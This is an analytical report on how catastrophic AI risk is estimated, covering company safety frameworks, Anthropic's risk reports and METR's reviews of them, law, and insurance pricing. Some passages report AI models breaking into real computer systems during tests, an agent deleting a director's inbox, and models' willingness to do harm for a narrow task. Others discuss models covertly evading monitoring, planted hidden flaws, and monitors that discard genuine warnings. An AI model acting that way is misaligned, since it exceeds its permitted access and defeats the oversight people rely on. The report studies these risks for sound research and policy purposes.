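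The count is useful even without that second number. If near misses double from one year to the next while reporting and safeguards stay the same, the risk has probably risen, whatever its level. A rise in reports can also mean people have become better at noticing near misses.

Individual incidents can disprove an estimate that treats some step as nearly impossible. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort money from 17 organizations within a month. They also describe a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign, discovered later that year, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. But neither case shows how many similar attempts failed, which an analyst needs to know to estimate the chance of success.

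The SaferAI report describes the same gap in ordinary cybercrime data. Attackers reveal little about their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and nobody can report an attack they haven't detected. Information on how often each step of an attack succeeds is especially rare.

For cybercrime, analysts can at least look for a change in total losses. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* is meant to provide a baseline for this, and raises the question of whether a 10% increase because of AI should be enough to require new safeguards. Cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a 10% increase would be tens of billions, but it could still be hard to detect. In one survey that the SaferAI team used, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in the next. Swings of this size would hide a 10% error in a model's estimate,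 though yearly totals could still reveal a tenfold error.

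## How frontier safety frameworks use risk estimates

Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which AI companies explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most advanced models. Under these frameworks, the leading developers rely mainly on tests of what a model can do, and they don't let an estimate of catastrophic risk decide a release by itself. Nobody can yet check most of these estimates against outcomes.

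### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares three quantities that a company or regulator could limit.

A compute threshold is a set number of calculations used to train a model, above which extra requirements apply. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer has extra duties. Developers can count these operations and forecast them before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to harm, partly because better algorithms can make a model more dangerous without more compute. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that need a closer look.

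A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Capabilities are harder to measure than compute but easier than risk.

A risk threshold sets a limit directly on the probability and severity of harm. A company might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

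Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best of the three in principle, but in 2024 they thought risk estimates were too unreliable to base a release decision on. They advised companies to choose a risk threshold first, use a model of the path to harm to work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then test their AI models for those capabilities.

Suppose a company will accept a 0.1% yearly chance of a certain biological attack. It estimates the chance at 0.02% if its AI model can explain the published methods, and at 0.3% if the model can also correct a novice's laboratory mistakes. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at the ability to correct mistakes, and a model with this ability needs safeguards that cut the risk by at least two-thirds. The company still depends on a risk estimate, but it makes the estimate in advance and uses it for many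 releases. Koessler and colleagues add that the estimate should inform the capability threshold but not determine it.

Companies have followed only part of this advice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capability instead of probability. Most of the frameworks that followed set capability thresholds but no numerical limit on risk from which to derive them. SaferAI's cyber models have improved the methods for deriving such thresholds by linking test scores to yearly damage. Anthropic has taken a different approach since February 2026, publishing an estimate of overall risk in words but no limit to compare it with.

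### The numbers in company frameworks

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. Only the automated research threshold has numerical limits. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

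The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state an acceptable probability of such harm. One test for the Critical level of self-improvement is whether AI makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

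Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This is close to a risk threshold, but the framework gives no figure for how much expected harm is too much.

xAI's framework of August 2025 has limits on how a model behaves. To be deployed, a model has to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about such things as biological weapons, and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure.

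| Company | Numerical limit | Consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Replacing research staff at up to five times the cost, or twice the speed of AI progress | Stronger security and monitoring, and an outside review if the public risk report leaves out important information |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times the speed of AI progress in 2024 | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
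| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | About twice the speed of AI progress in 2020–2024 | Review of security and deployment safeguards |
| xAI (August 2025) | One in 20 restricted requests answered, or lies in half the cases on MASK | The model does not meet the conditions for deployment |

None of these numbers is a probability of harm. xAI's limits are the easiest to check, because a tester can count how many dangerous requests the model answers, but they don't measure how much danger remains. If a model answers 5% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. That answer could be anything from useless to the only information the attacker was missing.

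SaferAI's scheme for rating how well companies manage risk gives some credit for a risk tolerance stated in words, more for one that gives a scenario a numerical probability, and the most for one that puts numbers on both probability and severity. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and the totals ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52%. SaferAI found that almost none of the companies had a quantitative risk tolerance. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, after these ratings, but the new version does not set a probability limit either.

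The rewrite weakened the link between thresholds and decisions. Under the previous version, Anthropic committed to bring its models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now treats the full set of safeguards as a recommendation for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument yet that catastrophic risk is contained. GovAI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that admitting these competitive constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

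### Verbal levels in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the company's marginal risk being small.

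In the February report, Anthropic summed up its ratings of four kinds of risk as "low" and concluded that the benefits of its work to society outweighed the risks, because continuing kept the company able to do beneficial things. It did not quantify the risks or the benefits, so nobody can calculate how far the risk was from the break-even point.

The company did put a number on severity for sabotage by its own models. It gave priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of a later global catastrophe by half or more, but it doesn't state the starting chance. An increase of half adds a full percentage point to a 2% chance but only a hundredth of a point to a 0.02% chance.

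The August report, which covers models up to July 15, has a more formal argument about misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's close reading of its 186 pages, describes how Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and breaks the risk from each into three factors:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated.

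The table puts the company's judgments into this form.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and present in most situations | Very low | No level given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and present only in particular situations | Low, judged together with harm | Low, judged together with probability | Low |

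This makes each step of the argument easier to criticize, but verbal estimates can't be multiplied until someone assigns them numbers. On the US intelligence agencies' official scale, "very unlikely" means a 5–20% chance. Suppose a reader applies that range to unknown misalignment in most situations, and takes "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that 40% of the harm remains. The first and third factors then multiply to 2–8%. Few people would call that "very low" for a threat that could lead to a global catastrophe, although the second factor, which this calculation leaves out, could make the risk much smaller. Anthropic may well have had lower numbers in mind, but the report doesn't define its terms.

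The factors also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's monitoring. If this claim is wrong, two of the three factors would be higher, because misalignment is more likely to exist without anyone knowing and the company is less likely to stop the harm.

The company can partly measure the third factor, because it can test its monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, its automated monitors pass suspicious activity to a second stage that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two cases, the second stage also discarded most of the genuine warnings. Anthropic also discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt that staff would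 notice serious misalignment.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic concluded that its argument probably still supported "very low" for misalignment, but rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Greater uncertainty is a defensible reason to raise an estimate of expected harm, since it usually raises the mean. But in the February rating for novel weapons, Anthropic instead mentioned uncertainty beside the label, so readers can't tell which of the other labels already allow for it.

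Mowshowitz noticed that the overall rating could not have been "very low" anyway, because Anthropic rates one part of the total risk as "low" and the total can't be smaller than any of its parts. That part is the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden flaw that an employee plants in a model.

Companies can also use the same label for different levels of risk. In its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low", but higher than for previous models. The label alone would not have shown that difference. In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low", without making clear when "very low" stopped applying. Accounts of the rating for automated research also conflict. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a cybersecurity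 blog, describes it as staying at "low", but the February table has "very low".

### A safeguard that wasn't running

The rating for known chemical and biological weapons changed for a different reason. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that could help someone make such a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it wrote its February report, and in August it changed the February rating from "very low" to "low".

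The company's mistake was to assume that a safeguard was working everywhere, not to misjudge what its models could do. A small exception can matter a great deal when a safeguard is otherwise effective. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of dangerous requests. If 1% of those requests come through a channel with no classifiers, the number that succeed almost doubles, and if 10% do, it is about 11 times as high. Contractors were probably much less likely than other users to want a weapon, so the real increase may have been small, but better tests of the models would not have revealed it.

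The February rating was wrong the whole time it was in force, and the company found the mistake by checking its own systems, not by observing harm. Companies can look for this kind of error much more easily than they can check the probability of an attack.

### Decisions after the August report

Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public ones, but that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic may be withholding the model because of higher risk or, as Mowshowitz suggests, because it is too specialized for general use or because the company doesn't want to help competitors move faster. Before using Model 2 widely inside the company, Anthropic held a short review and first tried it in places with better controls.

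The company based its clearest release decision on capabilities. It released one powerful model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards removed and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. This decision required evidence that the model could do dangerous things, but not an estimate of how often people would use it to do them.

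The incidents that raised the misalignment rating also led Anthropic to change its practices. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic blamed the break-ins on poor operational security and on models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and listed changes it had made over the previous month. It would presumably have made these changes regardless of how it rated the overall risk.

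Anthropic's policy doesn't require any particular action when a rating rises from "very low" to "low". Koessler and colleagues say a risk threshold can be qualitative, such as a rule to proceed only if risk is "low", though they consider such thresholds very uncommon in regulation. Anthropic's February conclusion resembles this rule. If "low" is the highest rating at which Anthropic would proceed, the increase in August made no difference, and the important boundary is between "low" and "medium". Mowshowitz would be inclined to rate misalignment risk "medium". Because Anthropic hasn't defined "low" or "medium", he and the company can't tell whether they disagree about the risk or only about what to call it.

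### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed parts of both reports. Its first review examined the February report's claim that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim, and said it would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report alone.

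Much of the problem was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticized its small sample and the wording and lack of detail of its questions, and said it had found in its own research that it was hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even a unanimous result from a small sample is weak evidence. If 15 people all said that a model couldn't replace a researcher, up to 18% of their colleagues could still disagree. METR also objected that the report neglected the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it.

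METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of its review, there was more evidence, including from METR's own tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The conclusion was right despite the weak argument, probably because the model was still well short of the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and discussed the planned changes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

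By the summer, Anthropic's models were closer to the threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold. Anthropic believed that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two.

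A small error is enough to cause this disagreement. In Anthropic's example, more compute and better algorithms together have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale in a normal year. Progress at twice that speed would mean two ninefold increases in one year, or an 81-fold increase. If a year instead brought a 40-fold increase, the speed would be ln 40/ln 9, or 1.7 times normal, which is below the twofold threshold. But if a normal year's increase is really sixfold, the speed would be ln 40/ln 6, or 2.1 times normal, which is above it. Anthropic also has to judge how much of the increase is due to AI, which requires estimating how fast its staff would have worked without AI.

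Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to put into practice. On July 8, a week before the date the August report covers, it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors offset this and overall progress stays constant. It reasoned that the trend might simply continue in that case. Mowshowitz expects developers to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would prefer them to keep it even if doing so has some drawbacks. A company that can move the threshold can pass without understating its estimate.

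The disagreement had little immediate effect. Anthropic treats the doubling as an early warning and is most worried about a much larger increase in effective scale, of a thousandfold or more within a year. If Anthropic had agreed that a model was over the threshold, its policy would have required an outside review of any report with important omissions, but METR was already reviewing this part.

Outside reviewers have had varying access and independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the automated research review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had.

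### What the law requires of an estimate

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It can give these estimates as numbers, in a risk matrix, or in words such as "moderate".

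The developer also has to decide in advance what risk is acceptable. The Code calls for measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. Developers may add risk estimates to these tiers. When comparing a model with the tiers, the developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk and about how well safeguards work. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it or hold back the model. But the Code doesn't specify a maximum probability or how large the margin should be. A developer could meet the requirement for an estimate with one that is wrong by a factor of 100.

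California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, but it sets no probability at which a risk becomes material. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A regulator could more easily prove that a company had misreported whether its classifiers were running than that it was wrong to call a risk "low".

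The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer whose model was close to posing an unreasonable risk would have needed a risk estimate good enough to defend in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure rules close to California's. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027.

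A developer can't simply reuse one estimate for all these purposes, because they concern harms of different sizes. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people, while the California law covers harms starting at 50 deaths or serious injuries. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event ten times rarer, an attack that kills more than 50 people is 100 times as likely as one that kills more than 5,000. A fair rating of "low" for the risk of the larger attack could therefore be misleading if applied to the smaller one.

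### The link between capability and harm

A capability threshold contains an implicit risk estimate, because whoever sets it has to assume how much harm a model with that capability would cause. If the assumption is wrong, the company can measure the capability perfectly and still make the wrong decision.

Suppose a company will accept a yearly risk of 0.1%, and thinks that a model scoring 60 on a test of biological skills would pose exactly this risk. It also thinks the risk doubles with every ten points. For a score *s*, its estimate is

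*p* = 0.1% × 2^((*s* − 60)/10).

If the test score is off by five points, the risk estimate is off by a factor of 1.4. But the company might also have misjudged how many people would attempt an attack or what would stop them. The threshold should have been 27 instead of 60 if this makes all its estimates ten times too low, or 93 if it makes them ten times too high.

If the two errors are independent and of these typical sizes, the combined error is a factor of about 10.3. A perfect test would reduce this only to 10, so further work on the test would hardly improve the threshold. A better understanding of attackers could improve it a great deal.

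Some evidence suggests that the link between test scores and real-world risk is weak. AI matched expert virologists on a written test, but seems to have helped people in the Active Site laboratory trial less than forecasters had expected. A threshold based on the written test would have made the models look more dangerous than one based on practical results. Tests could also understate the danger, because a model might fail a test of every step and still give a skilled attacker the one piece of advice they lacked.

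The link between a test and the capability it represents can be uncertain too. To judge whether a model could replace its research staff, Anthropic measures how often the model can find the cause of problems that staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%, and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace the staff would score about 85%. How close Model 2 is to the threshold depends much more on that 85% than on the precision of the 62.8%. If a model scoring 65% could replace the staff, Model 2 would be just below the threshold.

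An error in the assumed link between capability and risk is shared by all models, so it puts the threshold in the wrong place for every model without changing how they rank. The link also changes over time. A given capability would become less dangerous with better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and more dangerous if more people were willing to attack. A company that never updates its threshold would account for neither change.

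Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a safety margin of sixfold effective compute between a model and the next capability threshold. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to predict the right size for a buffer. Such a margin can allow for a model that improves between tests, or one that testers have underestimated. It doesn't help if the threshold is set too high, unless the margin is large enough to cover that error too.

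How accurate a capability threshold must be depends on what crossing it triggers. In the example, a score of 60 means an estimated risk of 0.1%. A $50 million safeguard that halves the chance of a trillion-dollar loss breaks even at a risk of 0.01%, so adding it at that score would still break even if the risk estimate were ten times too high. Developers have already acted on this reasoning. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed its biological weapons threshold, and OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent in July.

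A threshold that stops development or release has to be more accurate, because a mistake has larger consequences. The $5 billion delay breaks even at a risk of 1%, which corresponds to a score of 93. If the assumed link between score and risk could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the right score for triggering the delay could be anywhere from 60 to 126, although the test's maximum score is 100.

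## What insurers need in order to price AI risk

An insurer has to set a price for a risk, whereas a developer can add a cheap safeguard without knowing exactly how large the risk is. A premium has three parts: the claims the insurer expects to pay, its expenses, and a loading, which is an extra charge for uncertainty and for the capital the insurer holds against years with unusually high claims.

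Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 one-year policies to companies that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a $10 million claim. The insurer expects ten claims, which would total $100 million, or $100,000 per policy. If the claims are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 3.1, so the total typically differs from $100 million by about $31 million. To pay every claim in all but the worst year in 200, the standard in EU solvency rules, the insurer needs $190 million. Premiums provide $100 million of this, and investors must provide the other $90 million. If investors want a 10% return, the insurer adds a loading of $9,000 to each premium. Expenses add another $30,000 per policy, which brings the premium to $139,000.

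The table compares this portfolio with two others. In the second, the chance of a claim is 2%. In the third it is still 1%, but part of the risk comes from an AI model that many customers use. Each year there is a 1% chance that the model fails and causes claims on a fifth of the policies at once.

| Portfolio | Expected claims | Standard deviation | Money needed for the worst year in 200 | Premium per policy |
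|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance, independent claims | $100 million | $31 million | $190 million | $139,000 |
| 2% chance, independent claims | $200 million | $44 million | $320 million | $242,000 |
| 1% chance, with a shared failure | $100 million | $201 million | $2.1 billion | $330,000 |

Selling more policies makes the total more predictable when claims are independent. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 policies reduces the standard deviation from 31% of expected claims to 10%. But selling more policies doesn't help an insurer that charges for a 1% chance when the true chance is 2%, because the error affects every policy. With 1,000 policies, the insurer would have $109 million of premiums left after expenses and $90 million of capital, which is enough for 19 claims when it should expect 20. It would lose $91 million on average and would be slightly more likely than not to run out of money.

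In the third portfolio, the insurer has the right probability for every policy and the right average total. But claims reach $2 billion in a year when the shared model fails, so most of the premium pays for capital that the insurer seldom uses. The amount of capital also depends on a probability that is hard to estimate. If the chance of a shared failure is 0.4% instead of 1%, the failure is rarer than once in 200 years and the same standard requires only about $200 million, so an insurer could meet the standard and still go bankrupt when the model fails.

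An insurer therefore needs a calibrated estimate of the average risk across its portfolio and an estimate of how claims cluster. Because customers choose whether to buy, it also needs to know which customers are riskier.

### Adverse selection

Suppose half of the 1,000 customers have a 0.5% chance of a claim and the other half have a 1.5% chance. The average is 1%, so a premium of $139,000 is right for the group. But the safer customers have expected claims of only $50,000 each, and many will decide that the cover isn't worth the price. If they all leave, the insurer should expect $75 million of claims on the remaining 500 policies but will have only $54.5 million after expenses to pay them. Economists call this adverse selection. It happens when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, and the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy.

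A competitor that could tell the two groups apart could offer the safer customers a policy for $90,000 and take them all. An insurer can avoid losing them by ranking customers correctly by risk, even if it doesn't know the exact probabilities. Once it has sorted customers into groups, it can use each group's claims to work out what to charge.

There is some evidence that adverse selection could affect AI insurance. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, describes a survey of 600 people in six countries who help choose their companies' insurance. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Demand was higher at companies that used generative AI often or had already had a severe failure. This shows that riskier companies want more cover,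 but not that adverse selection would follow. Insurers could avoid it if they can find out how much each company uses AI and what has gone wrong, and charge riskier companies more.

Insurers often can't price AI risk at present. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market. The survey found that insurers collect little data on customers' use of AI and can't always tell whether a customer uses AI at all.

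Allen's remedy is for governments to license independent organizations that check AI systems against agreed standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, funded the paper. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. If companies shop around for a lenient verifier, the riskiest could get the same certificate as the safest, and insurers would be no better at ranking their customers by risk. Allen replies that the proposed licensing laws bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that insurers would still be risking their own money.

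### How insurers work with poor estimates

A limit on each policy makes the premium less sensitive to the largest losses, which are the hardest to estimate. Suppose AI losses follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million. The average loss is $3 million if the exponent is 1.5 and $11 million if it is 1.1. If the policy pays no more than $10 million per loss, the average payout is $2.4 million with an exponent of 1.5 and $3.1 million with an exponent of 1.1. An insurer that can't tell which exponent is right could therefore misestimate its average payout by a factor of almost four without the limit, but by only about 30% with it.

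Insurers can exclude losses they can't price. If the policies in the third portfolio excluded the shared failure, customers would lose cover for a fifth of their expected claims. But the premium would fall from $330,000 to about $118,000, because the insurer would no longer need $2 billion of capital.

An insurer can also allow for error with a higher loading. If it doesn't know whether the chance of a claim is 1% or 2%, it can charge $242,000, which covers its costs either way. But if the chance is 1%, a better-informed competitor can undercut it. Jia and colleagues warn that such loadings could make cover too expensive for smaller businesses.

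Most commercial policies last a year, so an insurer can also correct its prices as claims come in. If the true chance in the example is 1%, the insurer will see 15 or more claims in only 8% of years. If the true chance is 2%, it will see 14 or fewer in only 10% of years. One year of claims is therefore usually enough to tell which price is right. Correction takes longer for liability insurance, because a lawsuit can arrive years after the harm. A year of claims also gives an insurer almost no information about the shared failure, because it has only a 1% chance of happening in any given year.

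### Exclusions and silent cover in 2026

In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, made three AI exclusions available for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and the other two each remove part of that cover (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). According to Allen, more than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of requests.

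Insurers won't necessarily use the AI exclusions they have permission to use. AIG has approval for one but says it has no current plans to apply it, and a lawyer quoted by Jergler expects the extent of their use to become clear only as policies come up for renewal. Some insurers have written much broader exclusions than ISO's. W.R. Berkley's covers claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone suing it mentioned AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

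Most insurers have neither excluded AI nor agreed to cover it, according to a September study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND, summarized in Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an AI loss, which insurers call silent cover. The insurer has then taken on a risk without charging for it, and the customer may have to go to court to find out whether the policy covers the loss. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), says insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced. It estimates that more than 90% of this exposure is in conventional policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance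 Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

Allen describes a much wider withdrawal of cover, based on a grid of 14 AI risks and eight types of business insurance in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked "excluded". But the grid doesn't show how much cover insurers have withdrawn because of AI, since most types of insurance have never covered most kinds of loss. An employment policy, for example, wouldn't pay for patent infringement even if no AI were involved.

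### The reasons insurers give

Insurers have said little in public about why they want these exclusions. In its filing, AIG calls generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and says claims will probably increase over time. The better-known explanation comes from a broker, Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. An insurer can raise premiums as claims increase, but the simultaneous losses Kalinich describes are more like the third portfolio, where premiums also have to pay for a large amount of capital.

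Other accounts suggest that insurers haven't calculated the risk. The broker Lockton Re said in February that general liability insurers don't currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. The Lloyd's survey reports that most of its answers reflected opinions instead of data. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence that AI risk is high, because an insurer with no estimate may exclude a small risk as readily as a large one.

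Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in an annual survey by the insurer Allianz, but AI isn't among the 20 largest causes of claims, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Allianz thinks insurers record AI-related claims as cyber, product liability or other losses. If AI makes cyber claims more common, a cyber insurer will see its total rise and can raise its average premium without knowing the cause. But it needs to know the cause to work out which customers are riskier, or how many claims one faulty model could produce.

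### Specialist policies

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018. It agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse. This is one of the easier AI risks to price, because the insurer can test the system first. If a system makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 tests, its error rate under those conditions is almost certainly between 2.5% and 3.5%. For a policy that pays when the rate exceeds 5%, the main uncertainty is then whether real use will resemble the tests.

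Testudo, which began selling AI insurance in January 2026, covers lawsuits against companies that use generative AI. Its policies apply to claims made during the policy period, so it doesn't have to predict lawsuits that may arrive years later. AIUC requires customers to pass an audit against its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. AXA XL covers some risks for companies that develop or run their own generative models. It doesn't offer this coverage to companies that use a service such as ChatGPT, whose workings neither the customer nor the insurer can inspect.

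Insurers could in principle set prices in much finer detail. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing AI agents by customer, by task and by the recorded steps of each run. This requires good records. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted a Meta director's inbox, and says it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why.

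The limits on specialist policies are low. Armilla, which is backed by Lloyd's insurers, offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company's October IPO filing also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

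### A first loss history

Romanosky and Robinson's RAND study is one of the first attempts to count AI losses for insurers. It covers 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. Misinformation or deepfakes featured in 599 of the incidents (84%), and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) accused developers of infringing intellectual property or training their models improperly. This leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else. Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses that merely use AI, which are most of the potential customers, barely appear in the data.

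To turn these counts into a premium, an insurer would also need to know how many companies were at risk. The other 99 lawsuits would mean that about 1% of companies faced a claim if 10,000 were at risk, but only about 0.01% if a million were. The number of companies using AI has also grown quickly, so a rise in lawsuits doesn't show that the risk to each company has increased.

Counts of AI lawsuits vary. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, cites more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, almost three times RAND's number. Wolfe Research, using a different definition, estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025 alone. An insurer that based its prices on one of these counts could charge several times as much as an insurer that used another.

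The size of a typical claim is uncertain too. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025), citing Testudo, reports median damages of $4 million in settled AI lawsuits. But a premium has to cover the average, which depends heavily on the largest cases. If 99 settlements cost $4 million each and one costs $1.5 billion, the average is about $19 million.

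Allen concludes that any premium is a guess, because one kind of failure, in which AI confidently produces false content, has led to losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong advice from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. His examples don't support such a strong conclusion, because they are very different events that would fall under different policies. The $1.5 billion case was about how Anthropic obtained books, and another example is a $25 million theft by criminals who used a deepfake. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue for treating AI liability in separate categories, which would give insurers a narrower range of losses to price in each.

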